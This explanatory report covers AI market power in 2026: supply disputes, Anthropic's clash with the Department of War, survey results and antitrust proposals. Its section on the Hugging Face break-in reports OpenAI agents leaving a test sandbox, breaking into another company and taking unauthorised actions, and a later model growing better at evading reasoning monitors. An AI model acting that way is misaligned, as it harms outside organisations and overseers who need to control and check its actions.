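Cursor makes a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several developers. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Fortune (2026) had described the deal as an effort to produce a coding agent that could compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

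On August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would provide no new ones before then. Their contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It alleged that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

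OpenAI also had a commercial reason to leave, because Cursor competes with its own coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon. Korinek and Vipra had worried that integrated firms might deny rivals an essential input, and OpenAI was openly threatening to do so. Programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, so they mainly stood to lose convenience and new models. They were not party to the contract and could only complain or switch tools.

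The cutoff never happened. On November 12, OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal covers the whole GPT-6 family, including the latest Astra, and adds protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output. The companies have not disclosed the financial terms.

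If OpenAI's worry was genuine, the new protections may have resolved it. Clubic relays other guesses from the technology site TechCrunch. OpenAI might want the tool's revenue before its share sale, and SpaceX might hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it already does to Anthropic for a reported $1.25 billion a month. Nobody outside the companies can tell which explanation is right. SpaceX was worth more than $2 trillion and had plenty to bargain with, but a start-up in Cursor's position might have lost its supplier.

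### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, including the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), but still barred them from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Anthropic refused on February 26. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this sequence of events from a court opinion.

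On March 3, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors may also have to identify and report any Anthropic products in their government work, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

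The two sides describe the prohibited uses differently. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is much broader than the two prohibitions in the court opinion. The article also says the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

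Anthropic could challenge the decision in court, whereas those refused access to Mythos Preview or Astra by a developer could not easily do so. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so there were two cases. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one law and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). The majority in Washington could therefore accept that Anthropic meant no harm and still treat it as a risk.

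The majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and partly on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms. The department argued that people could die if a model refused an order in battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objects that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the ruling could let the government punish almost any contractor that sets conditions.

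Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public.

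The case offers both support for the worry about concentrated power and some reassurance. Anthropic set limits on military AI that Congress had not set, and a different chief executive might have accepted Hegseth's terms. But the government could exclude Anthropic because other developers sell AI. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, its refusal would have had far more effect, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to take control of the company. The uses it refused, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, are among those that would help an official who wanted to evade the law.

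### The break-in at Hugging Face

From July 11 to 13, 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By OpenAI's account, nobody at OpenAI had intended this. The company was testing the agents without their usual safeguards and had meant them to stay in an isolated environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until July 20.

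OpenAI's staff therefore noticed what their own systems had done a week late. They were outclassed only in a narrow sense, and poor monitoring may be partly to blame. The victim knew about the attack before OpenAI did, so the agents had not evaded everyone. But the amount of activity made supervision hard. In an independent investigation published in August 2026, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 190 hours to look through them.

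Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a test and had no chance to object beforehand. OpenAI has since reviewed its agents' earlier activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The incidents may have varied greatly in seriousness, so they were not necessarily all break-ins.

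OpenAI increasingly uses AI to supervise AI. It set agents to attack its own research systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that gave models limited access to the internet. The company said that none of the routes out was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. It has also built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models and can stop them. But according to its safety report, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning, at least in some tests. If that continues, people will find it harder to check the work of both the agents and their AI supervisors.

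### The dropped pledge and the pauses

Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A revised policy without that promise took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two days later, Anthropic defied the Department of War at great expense. Because the company gave up one restraint as competition grew but kept another under government pressure, neither decision alone is a good guide to how it treats its commitments.

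The new condition makes sense for a firm in a race, since pausing alone may only give a competitor the lead. But since early 2024, no developer has kept a lead like GPT-4's. If that continues, developers will rarely have the significant lead that the condition requires for a pause.

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work later that year. Axios reported OpenAI's first pause in August, and Anthropic described its own that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

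| Developer | What it paused | When | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models for release | Announced August 18 | Two weeks |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Announced August 31 | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | 11 days |

OpenAI paused training in September after another research agent reached the internet through a configuration error. When training resumed, the company cut off internet access for its most capable models.

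The pauses show that a developer can stop briefly without a pledge or an agreement with its rivals. They are consistent with the theory that developers gain by racing, because each was short and followed incidents that had made carrying on less attractive. An 11-day pause is less than a quarter of the seven weeks that a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. Nobody yet knows whether either company would stop for six months while a rival overtook it, which is when an advance promise would matter most. The public also had to take the companies' word for what they had paused, since only an assessor with inside access could have checked.

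### How far the East India Company comparison holds

Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, thinks AI companies are becoming political powers in their own right. In a Bloomberg column that ThePrint republished as *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), he compares them with the British East India Company. The Company, founded by royal charter in 1600, came to govern much of India. It ran courts and had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. After it won the right to tax Bengal in 1765, it raised taxes during a famine that killed at least a million people.

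The comparison fits best on political influence. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held stock in the Company or were paid by it. Mukunda compares this to the $29 million that AI billionaires spent on one New York congressional primary in 2026, and to a G7 summit that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind attended alongside heads of government. The winner of the primary had co-sponsored an AI safety bill that the industry opposed, but Mukunda argues that other politicians will now fear a well-funded campaign against them. That is plausible, but one race can't show whether they do, and the AI firms and executives backed different candidates in it.

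Mukunda doesn't mention another similarity. The East India Company's directors in London made decisions for people in India who had no vote in London. A software firm in Nairobi likewise has no say over who gets Mythos or Astra, and its government has far less influence over an American developer than Washington does.

The largest difference is that the Company could use force. It could take a farmer's crop and imprison him if he resisted, whereas OpenAI can only refuse to sell him its products. No AI developer has an army, a court or the right to tax. Governments still buy and command the drones that Mukunda suggests might make soldiers unnecessary. When Anthropic tried to limit how one government used its model, officials excluded the firm from military work, and it could only challenge them in that government's own courts.

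The Company also began with a royal monopoly on English trade with Asia, while today's developers keep overtaking one another. Mukunda replies that their valuations make sense only if one of them becomes a monopoly, and that competition for power may otherwise grow more intense. The claim about valuations is too strong, because several firms could each justify a high valuation if the market grew large enough, although investors may well be betting on less competition than there is now.

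An essay in DT Next extends the comparison to large technology companies in general and notes that Nvidia's market value is roughly equal to Germany's GDP. But market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, while GDP is what a country produces in one, so Nvidia controls far fewer resources than Germany does.

Britain took over the East India Company's territory and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857, when the Company had ruled much of India for about a century. The historian William Dalrymple argues that governments still have the means to break up such firms but lack the political nerve, according to Common Dreams. Parliament had acted earlier, in 1773, when the Company was close to bankruptcy and needed a government loan. Parliament lent the money and passed the first major law to regulate how the Company governed. An AI developer's own government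 might gain similar leverage if the developer couldn't pay for the computing power it had ordered.

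## Surveys: how experts and the public judge the risk

Experts on AI-driven concentration of power estimate, on average, an 18% chance that it will cause a catastrophe by late 2030. This figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries up to three times between September and November 2025. The answers show which risks specialists would tackle first and where they disagree, but they can't establish the true chance of a catastrophe because there is no record of past cases to check them against.

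### How the panel worked

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a well-known colleague, and answering again lets experts correct answers to questions they misread.

Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Saeri and colleagues invited people from their own database, asked participants to suggest others, approached professional networks and let anyone nominate themselves. They could track the response among people from the database and those suggested by participants, and 163 of these 826 people (20%) took part. Of the 227 panellists who named a type of employer, 102 worked at universities and only nine at frontier AI companies.

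Panellists rated the severity only of risks they claimed to know about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. They did this once assuming no new safeguards, and again assuming that governments and companies would adopt "pragmatic", cost-effective ones.

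| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive races | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

These were the five most severe of 24 risks, but the first four are practically tied. The 95% confidence interval for power centralisation's 18% runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so its rank means little. The safeguards column is more informative. Panellists thought pragmatic measures would cut the chance of catastrophe by more than half for competitive races, but by only about two-fifths for power centralisation. One panellist explained that such measures are aimed at safety rather than competition, and that antitrust cases move slowly.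 But Saeri and colleagues defined "pragmatic" only loosely, so panellists may have had different policies in mind.

People who specialise in a risk probably worry about it more than others do. A separate question reduces this bias because it let every panellist choose up to three top concerns from the full list. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5% of panellists, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had picked three risks at random, 12.5% would have chosen each one. Concern therefore extends beyond the specialists, although three-quarters of the panel left power centralisation out of their top three.

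Saeri and colleagues give no overall figure in their main results for how much the ratings changed between rounds. One panellist described revising their scores for competitive races after reading other people's comments. But the later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in, which made it easy to leave them unchanged, so even very stable ratings would be weak evidence of firmly held views. At the end, panellists still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe from risks with no historical record, including power centralisation.

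### What counted as a catastrophe

The 18% refers to power centralisation, which the study defined as a concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. It is not the chance that a few people will permanently take over. Stead and Hobbs use a far stricter definition, which requires a small group to disempower most people irreversibly.

The definition of catastrophe was also broad. A harm qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or locked in authoritarian rule, among other possibilities. One panellist, rating unemployment on the same scale, pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a $100,000 salary for a year would reach the financial threshold, even if they all found work the next year and society gained overall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in may be closer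 in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Panellists used the same scale for every risk, so comparisons between risks are more useful than any single percentage. These comparisons suggest that experts take power centralisation about as seriously as AI-assisted weapons, but they don't show how many panellists were thinking of a dictatorship rather than a very uneven economy.

Interviews with researchers closer to the frontier suggest similar priorities. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, some from universities and others from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They most often raised concerns about power concentration and AI progress accelerating out of public view. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most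 severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company researchers can see unreleased models, but their employers' value depends on rapid progress, so it isn't clear whose judgement is better.

### Who should act, and who would suffer

The Delphi panel gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, scoring both groups 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. It scored users and the wider public at most 3 for responsibility but 4 or 5 for vulnerability. The panel reached a consensus that users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation.

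Panellists assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing power or data, and rated them the least vulnerable. This is surprising because five companies own most of the world's AI computing power and can favour some developers over others. The category may have been too broad, since it combined data-centre owners with data sellers. One panellist from an AI start-up did hold these companies highly responsible, and described how cloud providers had favoured large existing customers when chips were scarce.

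The word "responsible" combined the duty to act, the ability to act, and a part in causing the harm. The scores can't distinguish a regulator that has the duty but lacks the staff from a developer that has the skill but would lose money by using it. Even people who agree on every fact about AI can disagree about who has the duty to act, so better evidence wouldn't settle that question.

### When forecasters expect AI to outclass people

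Surveys of forecasters ask about outclassing more directly, but the dates they give depend heavily on the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting contests). Its report on the spring 2026 wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

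The research group AI Impacts asks instead when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its fourth survey, published in September 2026, uses answers from December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The technology site Cybernews used a third definition in its survey of 103 AI researchers, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), where AGI only has to match a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not trained for.

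| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 researchers (Cybernews) | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on many intellectual tasks | 22.3% say it already has |
| 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2042 |
| 1,580 researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | Even odds by 2098 |
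| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |

The Institute's dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If it does, there are even odds that it comes by 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance would not reach 50% until about 2057. These figures are rough because the expert with the median date may not be the one with the median probability.

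Definitions alone can't explain why AI Impacts got the earlier date, because its milestone should, if anything, come later. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people would pass almost all of the Institute's test, which ignores physical work and allows a much higher cost. AI Impacts surveyed people who publish at AI conferences, while the Institute also asks economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress. The Institute's question also requires a product on sale and a majority of panellists who accept that it qualifies, which could make its date later.

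Respondents to the AI Impacts survey expected every occupation to be automated 56 years after machines could do every task, compared with a gap of 69 years in the previous round. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers can't fully explain the gap.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, found that the central estimates for the arrival of AGI from prediction markets and models based on computing trends fall in the 2030s. None of these methods has a record of predicting AGI correctly, so there is no good reason to rely on any one date.

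### Forecasts that progress has overtaken

Researchers have repeatedly brought forward their estimates of when machines will be able to do every task. The date by which they gave this even odds was 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Forecasters who can foresee that their next estimate will be earlier should already have moved their current one, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier estimates were too late.

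A shorter-term forecast gives more direct evidence that experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks. In April and May 2026, the Institute asked experts to predict the longest software task that the best AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, within three weeks of the survey opening and before it closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This was nearly all the progress the median expert had expected over about eight months.

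The median expert also gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks at this success rate by 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028. If the length of tasks AI can manage doubled only once a year from the Mythos result, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2027. Still, a poor forecast about software tests doesn't show that the 2050 date, which concerns whole occupations, is wrong by as much.

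### Who replies, and what they are asked

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10%. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried researchers are. Suppose 200 of 1,000 invited researchers are very worried. If 20% of them reply but only 7.5% of the others do, the survey gets 40 replies from very worried researchers and 60 from others, so 40% of respondents are very worried, compared with 20% of those invited.

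Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 round may have been biased towards alarm. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The organisers found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates in 2023. This makes bias between those groups less likely, but it can't rule out a difference in response rates between worried and unworried people within them. People at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers and those companies publish less than they used to.

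Wording can change the results just as much. In the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. But when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. These results can both be true, since someone may think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about something happening now. The 51% figure also doesn't measure how many people fear rule by a few humans, because the question combined extinction with loss of power.

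AI Impacts asked its respondents how concerned they were about separate scenarios. Between 69% and 72% expressed substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and about growing inequality. Only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These researchers were more often worried about what people would do with AI than about AI acting by itself.

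The Institute's panel had a subtler wording problem. In an earlier wave, experts estimated what share of panellists would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of AI in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised the report for presenting such answers as probabilities. Every expert could expect 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario and still think it had almost no chance of being right. The Institute later corrected its report.

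### What the public expects

Americans are less hopeful about AI than experts are, but the size of the gap varies by survey. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Portfolio, found that 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of AI experts. When the Institute asked a similar question in April and May 2026, 42.0% of its public panel and 57.5% of its experts answered positively.

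The two groups of experts gave almost the same answer, so wording probably doesn't explain most of the 25-point difference between the two public figures. The choice of respondents is a more likely cause. The Institute weights its public panel to match the American population, but most members are unusually engaged and had taken part in earlier research. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for the interest in AI that keeps people answering questions about it. Opinion may also have changed between the two surveys.

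The public also predicted slower progress than the experts did on most of the Institute's forecasts, and was more pessimistic about AI's effect on people's abilities. Only 36.9% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions and 39% thought it would make them worse, while 58.3% of experts expected an improvement. The worry that people will come to depend on AI for their judgement is therefore common outside the field.

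People who expect harm don't necessarily support a particular law. AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Faster and slower development were each chosen by 34%, while 29% preferred the current pace. Many more, 72%, wanted additional research on AI safety, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. Almost 40% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but that survey had only 103 respondents, so the difference from 34% is too small to show a change of opinion.

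Pew and the Institute asked the public about AI's effects, so their surveys don't show whether people trust the companies, fear that too few of them will control AI, or want the government to intervene. Someone who distrusts OpenAI may distrust regulators even more. More people would probably agree that the government should limit one company's control of AI than would agree if the question added "even if the best systems then cost more". A poll that states the cost is a better guide to whether voters would keep supporting a law once they had to pay for it.

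## Laws and proposals that would spread capability and income

The argument about AI and power begins with the claim that only a few firms build the strongest systems. Competition law targets that concentration. Open models and public computing would let more people build and use strong systems, even if there were still only a few leading firms. Windfall payments, taxes and public shareholdings would not reduce concentration or prevent people from being outclassed, but they could stop people from becoming poor as a result.

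### Investors that are also suppliers and rivals

American competition law has three main rules. Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Section 2 bans monopolisation. Section 7 of the Clayton Act (1914) bans mergers and share purchases that may substantially lessen competition. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) share enforcement.

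In January 2024, the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions about their partnerships in AI. Its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The contracts required the developers to spend much of this money on the investor's cloud services, so part of each investment returned to the investor as revenue.

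The investors also gained information. At least one could see its partner's customer numbers, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One described its partnership internally as a "multi-year crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. The FTC pointed out when it released the study that all three investors develop competing models.

Staff thought the partnerships might leave other developers short of computing power and make it expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to change supplier. One of the cloud companies wrote in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Staff did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and said that judging the effect on competition would require evidence from firms outside the study.

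Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the study, but in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* he told readers to skip the section on possible harms or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions. That is a fair objection to the predictions, but the contracts are good evidence of how much the developers depended on their investors. Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, agreed that the agency must prevent large technology companies from controlling AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat.

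Owning part of a rival weakens the incentive to compete with it. According to Sharma, Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, a stake valued at $135 billion. If Microsoft's model wins a customer who would have brought OpenAI $100 in profit, Microsoft gains $100 but its share of OpenAI's profit falls by $27, leaving a net gain of $73. Sharma also cites Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, who feared that OpenAI might leave for Amazon's cloud and share a major innovation with Microsoft's competitors. Sharma wants regulators to unwind such stakes, using the provision on minority shareholdings in the 2023 merger guidelines.

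Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that new firms have always raised money from older successful ones, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they cooperate. Forcing cloud companies to sell their stakes in AI companies could also backfire. Google has its own chips, cloud and AI laboratory, so its independent rivals might fall behind if they lost the backing of other cloud companies. Regulators could allow the investments but limit exclusive contracts and the investors' access to confidential information.

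### Enforcement is slow

The FTC has been investigating Microsoft since 2024. According to News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices*, the FTC has asked whether Microsoft abandoned AI projects of its own because of its investment in OpenAI. The FTC is also examining licensing terms that British regulators had already studied. Sophia's *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices* reported that in February 2026 the FTC demanded information from at least six of Microsoft's competitors, partly about how Microsoft bundles AI with its other software. In July, it was still an open question whether these practices lock customers in, according to Kim's *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (2026).

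Court cases take even longer. The government sued Google over internet search in 2020, won in 2024 and obtained a remedy in 2025. Mekki (2026) calls the verdict the federal government's first significant victory in a monopolisation trial in more than two decades. The Sling objected that Google could still pay Apple billions of dollars a year, although the court banned exclusive contracts. At the remedy hearings, government lawyers had suggested that generative AI might be the best hope for competition in search, but that depends partly on Google not dominating AI too.

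The top-ranked model usually keeps its place for only weeks, so a five-year antitrust case could end in a ruling on a market that had since changed greatly. The threat of a case may still deter some exclusionary contracts. The FTC opened an inquiry into AI developers in September 2026, but *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as an investigation into harm to consumers. That could change how developers treat their customers without bringing in new competitors.

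### When a firm grows by itself

If five firms have market shares of 30%, 20%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and the largest buys one with 20%, its share rises to 50% and the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index rises from 2,200 to 3,400. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the American antitrust agencies would presume that this merger was illegal. If the largest firm instead releases a better model and wins all of that rival's customers, so that the rival closes, the shares end up the same but there is no merger to review.

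Section 2 only partly closes this gap. It covers firms that gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, as the court found Google had done, but American courts allow a monopoly that results from a better product. A developer that pulled ahead by using its own models for research might therefore break neither rule. If it kept its best model to itself, it might not have a large market share at first.

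Partnerships can also escape merger review. In March 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft's influence had not grown into control.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers, regardless of how those platforms grew. A firm normally qualifies if it is worth at least €75 billion and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above a rival's. The European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. But the Act covers only the services it lists, such as search engines, operating systems and cloud computing, and the 2022 text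 does not list AI models.

Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that competition law is necessary but not enough, because ten AI products may all depend on one cloud company or chip supplier. In his review of human rights in the EU, he asks whether people can contest a provider's power in practice, by understanding its decisions, negotiating terms, changing provider or obtaining a review. He thinks the danger is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them.

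By these standards, ChatGPT is a fairly mild case because a dissatisfied user can switch to Gemini. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was more serious because a European bank outside the programme couldn't buy an equivalent tool and had no obvious way to appeal.

The bank would have struggled to turn these concerns into a legal claim. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but does not directly bind private developers. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental-rights assessment only from certain organisations that use high-risk systems. Marciniak also suggests using public contracts. A government that buys AI could insist on records it can take to another supplier, access for independent auditors and a workable plan for leaving. This gives a large customer bargaining power, but doesn't directly help people who buy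 nothing from the developer.

### Break them up, or regulate them as utilities?

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in a 2024 article that AI has features of a natural monopoly. They suggested remedies including utility regulation, public funding for competitors and a publicly run alternative. As Goldstein and Salib summarise their case, waiting would give a future monopolist time to become strong enough to resist regulation.

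Utility regulation allows one firm to dominate but controls its prices and quality. In the earlier example, a regulator could let one firm charge $3 a unit, just enough to cover its costs. Three firms, each training its own model, would need to charge $5 a unit and would together spend $20 billion more than the single firm.

Goldstein and Salib think this would be a disaster for an industry that changes so quickly. A regulator would have to specify quality or choose among proposals, while even leading researchers disagree about which methods will work. They would rather let several firms spend heavily on their own attempts, most of which will fail. On this view, part of the extra $20 billion that three firms spend on training pays for finding out what works.

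Utility regulation could also encourage a spending race. Regulators often let utilities earn a fixed return on their investment. At a 10% return, a developer would earn $1 billion a year on a $10 billion training run and $3 billion on a $30 billion run, even if customers gained little from the larger model. A regulator could refuse to count wasteful investment, but would first have to judge which training runs were wasteful.

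Goldstein and Salib also deny that AI is a natural monopoly. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, an imitator two years behind would pay an eighth of the original cost. They compare this to a railway whose rivals' cost of laying the same track halves every eight months. They also argue that user data no longer gives the leaders much advantage, because models now improve mainly by attempting difficult problems in virtual environments that engineers build.

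Evidence since then supports only part of Goldstein and Salib's case. As they would expect, open models have stayed within a few months of the leaders. They also conclude that training costs are not a serious barrier, estimating that GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train and perhaps $5 billion a year to serve to users. But Anthropic's accounts show that at least two-thirds of its computing goes to training, research and internal use rather than to serving customers. Goldstein and Salib also leave out chips and cloud computing, which they agree look more concentrated than models.

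They conclude that the best response to market power in AI may be to do nothing for now, because some extra profit rewards invention. They support regulating other dangers, and their scenario for 2045 illustrates why market power isn't the only kind of power that matters. In it, the world economy produces $672 trillion a year and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion. Competition holds profit margins to 1%, so each company makes only $100 billion in profit. Yet each would be immensely powerful because it would handle services worth about 1.5% of world output.

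Breaking up a developer would be easier than splitting a railway in one respect, because each successor could have a complete copy of the model. But the successors would have to divide the chips and staff, leaving each with less to train the next model, and they might race one another. Separating a developer from its parent cloud company would create an independent supplier without adding another developer to the race, but the developer would still need to rent computing power, possibly from its former owner.

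### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

In the earlier race example, an agreement to slow down would double both developers' profits and could also improve safety. But customers would wait longer for better models, and a court might see the agreement as a cartel.

This problem became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to slow the pace of the most advanced AI. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing protections, including a federal law on joint research, only partly cover such agreements. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

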